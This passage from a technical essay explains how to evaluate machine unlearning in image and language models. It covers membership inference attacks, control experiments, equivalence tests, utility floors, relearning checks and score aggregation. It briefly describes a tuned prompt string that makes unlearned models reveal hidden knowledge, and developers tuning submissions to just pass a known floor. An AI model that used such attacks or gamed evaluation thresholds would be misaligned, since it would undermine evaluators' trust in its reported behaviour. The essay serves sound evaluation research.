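Pooling evidence across texts can reveal a signal that is too weak to detect in a single text. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues argue that attacks still work on language models when the attacker tests several documents together and combines the evidence from their paragraphs. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single paragraphs, and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for training and unseen paragraphs. If the attacker averages the scores of 100 independent paragraphs that are either all from the training data or all unseen, the AUC rises to about 0.90. Paragraphs from one book aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Pooling doesn't help against a model with constant outputs.

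Image generators can also pass a chance-level detector test before any unlearning. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, removed the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits. Their method, UNO, trains on the retain set while pushing the gradients of the forget and retain losses towards right angles, so that changing one loss has little effect on the other. They then tested whether a loss-based attack could separate training pictures of the digit 1 from unseen ones. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, so lower is better.

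| Model | AUC on the forget set | 95% interval | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.484 | 0.459–0.506 | 20.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.507 | 0.483–0.531 | 612.3 |
| Alternating ascent and descent | 0.490 | 0.467–0.515 | 266.9 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.467 | 0.444–0.492 | 23.0 |
| UNO | 0.480 | 0.457–0.505 | 21.8 |

The gradient ascent model had collapsed, and its AUC was the closest to 0.5 of any model compared, although most of the differences are within the margin of error. The original model had forgotten nothing and also scored near chance, so none of these scores is evidence of forgetting. Mandal and Gottwald used the attack only to check that unlearning didn't make leakage worse, and their results support that.

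They also ran a different kind of test, on a generator of celebrity faces that they had made forget male faces. The loss-based attack scored between 0.501 and 0.509 on the unlearned models and 0.502 on the original. But when they trained the unlearned models for 50 steps on 20 male faces, the share of male faces among the generated pictures rose 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as it did for a model that had never trained on any. This suggests that the unlearned models still contained information about male faces. The attack was looking for something else, since a generator can draw men without remembering any particular photograph. The relearning test has the same blind spot for collapse, however. The gradient ascent model produced no recognisable 1s after the same treatment, so it looked like the most thorough forgetter of all. (Each of these relearning results comes from a single run.)

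### A stronger attack on the same models

An attack can also work well on the original model but miss traces that remain after unlearning. The main demonstration is a 2024 study by Hayes and colleagues, who trained 256 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Each classifier trained on a random half of the pictures, so a given picture was in the training data of about 128 classifiers. They then ran an unlearning method 40 times on every classifier, each time choosing 200 pictures from the same class to forget. This produced 10,240 unlearned models, and they used half to build attacks and half as targets.

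The common attack trains a logistic regression on the classifier's outputs to separate half of the forget set from an equal number of unseen pictures, then tests it on the remaining pictures. Its accuracy fell from more than 78% to less than 55% with the two best unlearning methods, Scrub and ℓ1-sparse. Since the attack had clearly worked on the original models, the unlearning might seem to explain the drop.

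But this attack applies one rule to every picture, and pictures differ in difficulty. A classifier may be more confident about an easy picture it has never trained on than about a hard one it has trained on and unlearned. Hayes and colleagues therefore adapted LiRA to unlearning. Their version, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each picture:

1. Collect shadow models that trained on the picture and then unlearned it, and others that never trained on it. For CIFAR-10, they used 128 of each.
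2. For each shadow model, take the probability *p* that it gives to the picture's correct label, and convert it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Fit a normal distribution to each group of values, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for the models that unlearned the picture, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ for the others.
4. Compute the same value, *o*, for the target model, and compare the heights of the two normal curves *N* at that point:

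P(unlearned) = *N*(*o*; *μ*, *σ*²) / (*N*(*o*; *μ*, *σ*²) + *N*(*o*; *μ*₀, *σ*₀²))

5. Answer "unlearned" if this is above 1/2, and "never seen" otherwise.

Suppose that for a hard picture, the values average 1 after a model unlearns it and 0 if the model never trained on it. For an easy picture, they average 5 and 4. All the standard deviations are 0.5. If the target model gives the hard picture a value of 0.8, the formula gives a probability of 0.77 that the model unlearned it. If it gives the easy picture 4.1, the probability is 0.17. A single cut-off that flags high values could not flag the hard picture without also flagging the easy one, even though the model is more likely to have unlearned the hard one.

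After unlearning with Scrub or ℓ1-sparse, the tailored attack, U-LiRA, had two to three times the common attack's advantage over guessing. For example, if the common attack is right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right about 58% to 62% of the time. The two attacks had performed similarly before unlearning, so a test on the original models would not have revealed this difference. They ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, which suggests that the common attack, which needs less compute, is still useful for comparing methods.

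The gap was larger on language models. Hayes and colleagues taught PaLM 2 random strings, invented personal details (such as a woman's salary) and false statements (such as that the moon is made partly of cheddar cheese), then tried to make it unlearn each set. U-LiRA stayed above 80% accuracy on the personal details and false statements throughout, while the common attack's results would have suggested that the unlearning had worked.

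Part of that success may reflect damage from unlearning rather than memory. In the PaLM 2 test, the comparison models had neither trained on the examples nor gone through unlearning, so an attack that detected only the side effects of unlearning would have done well. The CIFAR-10 experiment avoids this problem because all of its shadow models had unlearned something. For the same reason, it couldn't detect a collapsed model, and neither could RULI's leakage attack.

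U-LiRA also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, and Hayes and colleagues show that it can do poorly when unlearning produces a distribution with two peaks. When they unlearned one picture in 100 models that differed only in the order of the training data, U-LiRA gave the correct answer an average probability above 0.9 but was wrong about ten of the models. A chance-level result on a single model could therefore be an accident of that training run.

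### Controls on the original and retrained models

These experiments suggest running some controls before trusting a score of 0.5. The first is a positive control, which checks that the detector succeeds on the original model, where the forget set's influence is certainly present. The loss-based attacks on Pythia and on the image generators would have failed this control or barely passed it.

The positive control can be hard to pass if it uses ordinary examples. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* that a model often treats unseen texts much like training texts from the same source. Their version of the attack, U-LiRA+, adds mislabeled examples to the training data, such as "I love this movie so much!" labeled "negative". A model would be unlikely to give that label unless it had trained on the example.

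They tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model after training it to classify comments by the author's age group. At a 0.1% false positive rate, ordinary U-LiRA caught 21.0% of the forget set before gradient ascent and 1.6% afterwards. U-LiRA+ still caught 17.2% afterwards. This shows that the ordinary attack was too weak to support a claim of complete forgetting. It doesn't mean that the model retained 17% of ordinary comments, because planted examples are close to a worst case. Only someone who controls the training data can use this method, since the planted examples must be in the data from the start.

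The negative control is a retrained model, on which the detector should find nothing. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* runs both controls on many attacks. In one experiment, the forget set was a random 5% of the training pictures in CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. LiRA flagged 97.4% of these pictures as members on the original model, but also 69.5% on a model retrained without them. With that cut-off, LiRA would make even a perfect unlearning method look as if it had failed. Merlin, an attack that measures how the loss responds to small changes in a picture, failed the positive control, flagging 46.4% on the original model and 46.6% on the retrained one. The best attack overall flagged 100% on the original model and 23.4% on the retrained one.

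The choice of attack also affected which of two unlearning methods appeared closer to retraining, so evaluators should choose and check the attack before comparing methods. If the forget set and the unseen data don't match, the target is the retrained model's score, as in PrivLeak.

### A new detector for the changed model

As with deception probes, a detector that passes both controls may still not work well on the changed model, so the evaluator should also train a new detector on that model.

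Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, show why. They trained an encoder to represent tweets so that one classifier could predict a tweet's sentiment but an adversary could not predict its author's race. (The race labels were estimated from dialect and location.) After 50 passes over the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time on 10,000 test tweets. With that many tweets, chance would rarely shift the accuracy by more than one percentage point. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the adversary also scored about 50%, while new classifiers reached 57.3% to 63.1%.

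The adversary may have failed because the encoder kept changing to defeat it, whereas the new classifier had a fixed target. Elazar and Goldberg tried stronger adversaries. Training against five at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%. With ten, the system could no longer learn to predict sentiment. Sentiment accuracy also stayed at 50.0% when they gave a single adversary five times the usual weight. In these last two cases, a chance-level score for race would have meant little, because the representation no longer supported predicting sentiment either.

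Something similar can happen with membership inference. In the *Full-Pipeline Framework* experiments, LiRA was right 74.2% of the time on an ordinary classifier and 52.0% of the time on one trained with differential privacy. The accuracy of an attack based on a modified measure of the output's entropy fell only from 82.0% to 70.3%. Someone who had checked LiRA on the ordinary classifier and then relied on it alone would have thought the private classifier leaked almost nothing.

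A new detector needs separate test data, and the evaluator should check whether its score falls below chance as well as above it. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's runs, the new classifier predicted gender correctly only 42.8% of the time, so an attacker who reversed its answers would be right 57.2% of the time. A flexible new detector can also find signals that cancel out in the AUC.

These controls can separate a weak detector from a model with nothing to detect, but a broken model also has nothing to detect. Testing whether the attack can separate the retain set from unseen data helps to identify a broken model. If the model has forgotten only the forget set, the attack should still separate them nearly as well as before, as it did in the newsgroup experiment. The table shows the results we expect in simple cases.

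| Situation | Original model, forget set | Changed model, retain set | New detector on the changed model, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is too weak | Chance | Chance | Chance, unless the new detector is stronger |
| The model has forgotten cleanly | Succeeds | Succeeds | Chance |
| The model is broken | Succeeds | Chance | Chance |
| The old attack no longer suits the model | Succeeds | May fail | Succeeds |

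The retain-set comparison works only when the original signal is strong. In Mandal and Gottwald's digit experiment, the attack's AUC on the retain set was 0.534 for the original model and 0.504 after UNO, although the generated digits were still good. A little further training can apparently remove such a faint signal without breaking anything. A model can also keep the retain set but lose the rest of its knowledge, as SHA256's model did, and it would then count as having forgotten cleanly under the table's criteria.

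### Why "not significantly different from 0.5" isn't "equal to 0.5"

Suppose that a detector passes its controls and has an AUC of 0.53 on the unlearned model, measured on 100 forgotten and 100 unseen examples. If the true AUC is 0.5 because the two groups' scores have the same distribution, and no scores are tied, the standard error of the measured AUC is

SE = √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*))

where *m* and *n* are the sizes of the two groups. Here it is √(201/120,000), or 0.041. About 95% of measured AUCs would then fall within 1.96 × 0.041 = 0.08 of 0.5. The measured 0.53 is inside that range, so an ordinary significance test finds no difference from chance. But if the true AUC were 0.55, a test with samples of this size would miss it about three times in four.

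An evaluator who counts a non-significant result as success is therefore rewarding small samples. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. With a margin of 0.05, declared in advance, the model passes only if two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, reject both an AUC of 0.45 or lower and an AUC of 0.55 or higher. This means the whole 90% confidence interval, which extends about 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

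With 100 examples per group, the 90% interval extends 0.067 in each direction, so the model can't pass even if the measured AUC is exactly 0.5. This table shows how the test improves with more examples.

| Examples per group | 95% range around 0.5 | Chance of passing if the true AUC is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.114 | 0% |
| 100 | ±0.080 | 0% |
| 200 | ±0.057 | 7% |
| 570 | ±0.034 | 80% |
| 1,000 | ±0.025 | 97% |

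The figure of 570 follows from the margin of 0.05. A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.282 standard errors of the true value 80% of the time, so the margin has to cover 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors. The standard error can then be at most 0.05/2.927 = 0.0171. With *n* examples in each group, the standard error is about 1/√(6*n*), so *n* ≈ 570. Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples, so a margin of 0.025 would require nearly 2,300 per group.

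One of Mandal and Gottwald's experiments has too few pictures for this test. They made another generator replace golden retrievers with labradors, and had only 50 unseen pictures of each breed. For the golden retrievers, the original model's AUC was 0.544, with a 95% interval from 0.424 to 0.655. That interval includes both 0.5, which is chance, and 0.65, which would be a substantial leak.

The digit experiment had 1,135 pictures of the digit 1 per group, which is plenty for an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05. Both the collapsed gradient ascent model and the original model would pass, while gradient surgery would narrowly fail despite generating good digits. A larger sample doesn't make up for a weak attack. A sensible rule would be to run the test on the original model first and continue only if it clearly fails.

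Evaluations of deception probes are usually short of deceptive responses. Even with an unlimited number of honest responses, an evaluator would need about 285 deceptive ones for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.05. Asad and colleagues found that at most about one response in 100 was deceptive when they didn't ask for false answers. At that rate, collecting 285 would take about 28,500 scenarios.

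These calculations assume that the examples are independent and that the model is fixed. Several paragraphs from one book count as fewer independent examples than the same number from different books. The intervals also leave out the variation between training runs seen with U-LiRA on a single picture, so a claim about an unlearning method, rather than a single model, requires several training runs.

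The standard error formula also fails for a model with constant outputs, because ties make the measured AUC exactly 0.5 in every sample. If the evaluator estimates the confidence interval by resampling the examples, as Mandal and Gottwald did, the interval has zero width and the model passes the equivalence test with ten examples per group. Counting the ties would identify this model, but not one that outputs noise.

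## Which further checks exclude broken models, and how should they be combined?

A detector that passes all its controls still can't show that the model works, so evaluators have to measure that separately. Each common check misses some kind of bad model, but a model that one check misses often fails another.

### A floor on general ability

The commonest check is a minimum score on a general exam such as MMLU. Guessing earns marks on a multiple-choice exam, so the evaluator should subtract them before comparing models:

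share of ability kept = (unlearned model's score − guessing score) / (original model's score − guessing score)

In the SemEval competition, the original 7B model scored 0.494, and random guessing would score 0.25. The winning model scored 0.443, so it kept 79% (0.193/0.244) of the original's above-chance score. SHA256's model scored 0.275 and kept 10%.

The organisers set their floor at 75% of the original's raw score, which is 0.371. A model exactly on that floor keeps only 49% of the original's above-chance score, so the rule allows a model to lose about half its ability rather than a quarter. The problem is worse for weaker models. On the 1B model, picking answer letters at random would have passed a floor set the same way.

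A floor at 75% of the above-chance score would have been 0.433, and all five official top teams would have passed. A floor at 80% would have been 0.445, and the winner would have failed. Choosing between them means judging how much damage is tolerable, so the evaluator should choose before seeing any results.

Developers who know the utility floor can also tune their models to stay just above it. Ramakrishna and colleagues let each SemEval team submit up to five versions of its code, and counted the best one that didn't fall below the floor of 0.371. A team could therefore submit the same method at five strengths and let the organisers find the version that forgot most while still passing. A second exam that the developers don't know about would make this harder.

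Even a genuine MMLU score can miss a lot of damage, as Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They made Llama 3.2 3B forget the answers to 100 questions about five niche historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and used another 400 questions about the same topics as the retain set. The table gives some of their results, including those for their own method, JensUn.

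| Method | Forget questions answered | Retain questions answered | MMLU | Variety of wording | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 52.6% | 59.6% | 637 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0% | 63.8% | 57.5% | 442 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6.0% | 16.0% | 57.6% | 447 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32.0% | 84.2% | 57.7% | 101 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 19.0% | 51.9% | 56.6% | 628 | 0.47 |
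| JensUn | 0.0% | 52.3% | 59.9% | 592 | 0.47 |

A forget question counts as answered if the model correctly answers any of its 15 or more wordings. The variety score falls when a model keeps repeating the same pairs and triples of words. The win rate compares the model's replies to everyday instructions with the original model's replies, and 0.5 means equal quality.

Only the gradient ascent model looks broken on MMLU. Every other model kept at least 91% of the original model's above-chance score. But the gradient difference model often repeated a single token, and its replies were much worse than the original's. MMLU doesn't measure this because it never requires the model to write a sentence.

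A general exam also contains few questions about the forget topic. The model that answered a question about a forgotten author's father with "the the the the" had a nearly ideal utility score.

### Questions close to the forget topic

NPO's row in the table shows why evaluators need questions about neighbouring subjects. The model lost two points on MMLU, but its accuracy on other questions about the same historical topics fell from 52.6% to 16.0%.

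RMU did similar damage when used to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the Zephyr model. Overall MMLU accuracy stayed close to the original model's, but accuracy on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance level. Virology is one of 57 subjects, so losing it hardly changes the average.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that benchmarks of the time kept forget and retain questions too far apart. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested the two separately. They also tried questions that involved both.

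The first test put two TOFU questions in one prompt, one about a forgotten author followed by one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals replied only that it wasn't sure it could help, although it could answer the second question when that was the only one in the prompt.

They then took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the data RMU was meant to remove. The original model's accuracy generally rose, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy dropped by 28%, to near chance. This sensitivity to one irrelevant term was not visible in its normal MMLU score.

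Near-topic questions may not reveal a broken model if the developer has trained on them. Singh and colleagues trained the models on reworded versions of the retain questions. SimNPO then answered 84.2% of the retain questions, far more than the original model, but had the second-worst win rate in the table. A score well above the original model's therefore suggests that the model has learned the answers, and is weak evidence that it still works properly. The evaluator should keep some near-topic questions out of training altogether.

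A model that has forgotten nothing can also pass. On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues tested a keyword filter that replaced the model's reply with a refusal if the question or answer contained a forgotten author's name. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and affected none of the retain questions.

### The quality of the model's answers

Detecting damage on the forget topic itself requires examining what the model writes about it. Dorna and colleagues do this with a ready-made gibberish classifier, which should catch the model that repeats "the".

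The classifier scores only the answer, not whether it fits the question, so a model that replies to every prompt with the same well-formed sentence, such as a refusal, would get full marks. *Less is More* trains a model so that any prompt naming the target person puts it in an internal state associated with replies like "I'm not sure". If the effect spread to every prompt, the model would be fluent but useless. To try to prevent this, the method also trains the model to match the original on other names, including ones that resemble the target's.

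A simple extra check would catch models that give the same reply to every question. A judge sees two questions about retained topics and the model's two answers, in random order, and decides which answer belongs to which question. If the answers don't depend on the questions, the judge will be right half the time. Chance-level accuracy counts as failure here, so a model can't pass by losing information.

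Judged response quality is a broader test. Singh and colleagues had a language model mark replies from the unlearned and original models on a scale from 1 to 10, and calculated

win rate = (wins + half the ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

The win rate on everyday instructions exposed the gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO models, all of which had acceptable MMLU scores. But these instructions rarely touch the forget topic, so a model can have a good win rate and still write nonsense on that topic. For example, JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed string, normally "No idea", but according to its paper, meaningless characters such as "#" work equally well. A model trained with "#" could keep a win rate near 0.5 while answering every forget question with meaningless characters. The gibberish classifier would detect that model, and the win rate would detect many of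 the models that are fluent only on the forget topic.

### Relearning and compression

Evaluators can test whether a model still holds information it no longer expresses by retraining it briefly (relearning) or compressing its weights (quantisation) and checking whether the forgotten answers return.

These tests can reveal false forgetting, but a sufficiently broken model passes them, as the handwritten-digit generator did. Singh and colleagues found the same in language models. They ran unlearning on their historical questions for different lengths of time, then trained each resulting model for 600 steps on unrelated data.

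| Unlearning steps | Gradient difference: win rate | Gradient difference: forget questions answered after relearning | JensUn: win rate | JensUn: forget questions answered after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.18 | 51% | 0.44 | 27% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 48% | 0.44 | 24% |
| 600 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.45 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1% | 0.46 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0% | 0.39 | 8% |

(The win rates at 200 steps are slightly lower than in the earlier table, although the paper describes these as the same models.)

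Gradient difference with 2,000 steps does best here on the relearning test, but its win rate of 0.03 shows that the model had almost stopped producing usable text. JensUn's result at 2,000 steps is more convincing evidence of removal because the model still wrote reasonably well.

Relearning can also make a model that has forgotten appear to remember. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions improved substantially, although Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed and could not have known anything about these authors beforehand. The questions evidently share patterns that help with guessing.

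Prompts can also supply answers. One well-known attack searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before each question, makes an unlearned model reveal its knowledge. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to specify the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions, which takes about 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues tuned such a string on a model they had deliberately overtrained on the test questions. The string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

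Despite these problems, relearning can help show whether a model scores low because it lacks the knowledge or because it can't process the topic. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on an RMU model that scored 29.9% on hazardous biology questions. After training on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five unrelated examples can hardly have taught it the answers to over a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still there. However, when Feng and colleagues ran similar tests and scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, accuracy recovered much less, particularly for NPO.

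### How reliable are the metrics themselves?

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures of unlearning. They rated each one for faithfulness, which is its AUC on their 60 healthy models, and for robustness, which is how well its result holds up after relearning and quantisation. They compared each unlearned model's gain from relearning with that of a retrained model given the same relearning, to allow for what any model would learn from it.

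The four membership inference attacks were faithful (0.81 to 0.93) but not robust (0.48 to 0.57). An attack that performs at chance is therefore weaker evidence of lasting forgetting than its success on ordinary models would suggest. Extraction strength was the best measure overall, scoring 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.79 for robustness. It reflects how much of an answer the evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest correctly.

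Dorna and colleagues also tried a third test, in which they read answers from one of the model's middle layers. The altered models did so badly on everything that nearly all the measures scored 0.99 or 1 for robustness. A measure can't detect returning knowledge that the model can't express. The researchers left this test out of the ratings.

Their quantisation score had a related weakness. If *m* is the measured amount of remembered knowledge before quantisation and *m*′ the amount afterwards, robustness is the smaller of *m*/*m*′ and 1. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 therefore gets full marks, even if it happened because quantisation damaged the model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, count changes in both directions:

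*Q* = 1 − |*m*′ − *m*| / (|*m*′| + |*m*|)

The same fall now scores 0.67. They made a similar correction for relearning and tested 150 unlearned models. The membership attacks had a robustness of 0.58 to 0.68, which is higher than before but still mediocre. These attacks did well under quantisation, scoring 0.88 to 0.94, and poorly under relearning, scoring 0.43 to 0.53.

Lee and colleagues also propose the Unlearning Depth Score. They run the unlearned model on a forget question and insert its activations at one layer into the original model. If the original model can still predict the answer, the inserted activations must contain the knowledge. In one example, activations from a retrained model lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.30, while those from an unlearned model lowered it by only 0.30. The ratio of the second drop to the first, 0.23, suggests that most of the knowledge remained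 at that layer. The score averages these ratios over layers and questions.

Lee and colleagues' new measure had the highest overall rating of the 20 they tested, but it can't exclude a broken model. For example, if scrambled activations lowered the log-probability by 5, the ratio would be 3.8, but the method caps the ratio at 1. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that excessive unlearning then looks the same as perfect unlearning, and advise reading the score together with a measure of utility.

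### Traces that unlearning leaves behind

Another approach is to look for any sign that somebody has altered the model, since a broken model should have many and a retrained one has none. RULI's distance attack works this way, and so do the checks for odd answers that Tiwary and colleagues used.

But healthy unlearned models have traces too. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) tried to make three vision-language models forget questions about pictures, using six unlearning methods at three strengths. Of the 234 resulting models, 170 were healthy by their definition, which requires at least 70% accuracy on the retain set. They then compared each healthy model with a retrained one. Unlearning had moved 78% of the healthy models closer to the retrained model in accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but had moved 94% of them further away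 in internal activations.

As with FADE, the original, unaltered model does better on this second measure than nearly all the healthy unlearned models. An evaluator can use a search for traces to reject a collapsed model, but choosing the model with the fewest traces would often mean choosing the original.

### Averages, harmonic means and products

Most benchmarks combine their checks into one score, and the formula can determine whether a broken model wins. The table recalculates the SemEval results for SHA256's damaged model and the official winner, AILS-NTUA. The last two columns give calculated results for a model that outputs noise and for the original model with no unlearning. In the rows marked "corrected", the share of above-chance ability replaces the raw MMLU score.

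| Rule | SHA256 | AILS-NTUA | Noise | No unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (official rule) | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain average, corrected | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean, corrected | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, corrected | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting for guessing puts the winner ahead, even with a plain average. But the average still scores noise the same as the untouched model, because each gets full marks on one component and zero on the others. A harmonic mean or a product gives both zero.

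A harmonic mean can't replace a floor, though. SHA256's model would still have beaten four of the official top five without the correction, and even with it would have beaten ZJUKLAB's, which forgot well and kept 91% of its above-chance ability but failed the membership attack. Any very low component pulls a harmonic mean down sharply, so a useful model that fails the membership attack can rank below one that has lost most of its knowledge.

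The organisers of an earlier competition used a product. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe the 2023 contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which 1,121 teams tried to make a model that estimates age from photographs of faces forget some of the people it had trained on. The score was

final score = forgetting quality × (retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy)

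A model with half the retrained model's accuracy on both sets keeps only a quarter of its own forgetting score. The accuracies aren't corrected for guessing, which matters most when there are few possible answers. On the SemEval exam, a program picking letters at random would have kept 51% of the original model's raw score, so an uncorrected ratio would have cut the program's total by only about half.

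The forgetting score was itself hard for a broken model to pass. The organisers trained many retrained models and many unlearned ones, then looked for the rule that best separated the two groups' outputs on each forgotten photograph. If the rule has a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR, their estimate of how far apart the groups are is

ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)

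where δ is a small constant. With δ = 0, guessing gives an ε of 0, and error rates of 10% each give 2.2. Triantafillou and colleagues allowed rules with two cut-offs as well as one, because some unlearned models produced outputs bunched in the middle of the retrained models' range. A model with constant outputs would be an extreme case, and two cut-offs placed closely around its single value would identify it almost perfectly. For a large language model, however, training so many reference models would cost far too much.

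Evaluators should remove collapsed models before ranking the rest, because no formula works well on a mix of healthy and collapsed models. Khan and colleagues found that among healthy models, lower accuracy on the forget set usually meant closer agreement with the retrained model. Among collapsed models, this relationship was reversed. Membership inference was little help, since its correlation with distance from the retrained model was −0.14 (95% interval −0.33 to 0.06).

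### An order for the checks

An evaluator could combine these checks as follows.

1. Verify the detector and the data. The detector should succeed on the original model and find nothing on a retrained one. The original must have learned the forget set, and the retain set must not contain the same questions. Khan and colleagues found that MMBench, a popular set of picture questions, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split puts about half of the forget questions in the retain set as well.
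2. Reject any model that falls below a floor chosen in advance and corrected for guessing. Use an exam on which the original does much better than chance, and set a separate floor for near-topic questions that the developer hasn't trained on. Don't count a rejected model's detector score as a success.
3. Inspect the model's answers on the forget topic. Run a gibberish classifier on all of them, and have a person read a sample next to the questions.
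4. Compare the model's outputs with those of a retrained model, or test the same method on a smaller model for which retraining is affordable. Apply any relearning or quantisation to both models. Dorna and colleagues suggest keeping such tests for the final audit, since they need access to the weights and extra computing time.
5. Report every score separately, next to the scores of the original model and of a deliberately broken one. If the broken model does well in some column, readers will know that the column can't rule out collapse.

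SHA256's model would have failed at step 2, and the model that repeated "the" would have failed at step 3. A model that refuses every question about the forget topic could get as far as step 4, where the evaluator would see that a retrained model guesses plausibly instead of refusing.
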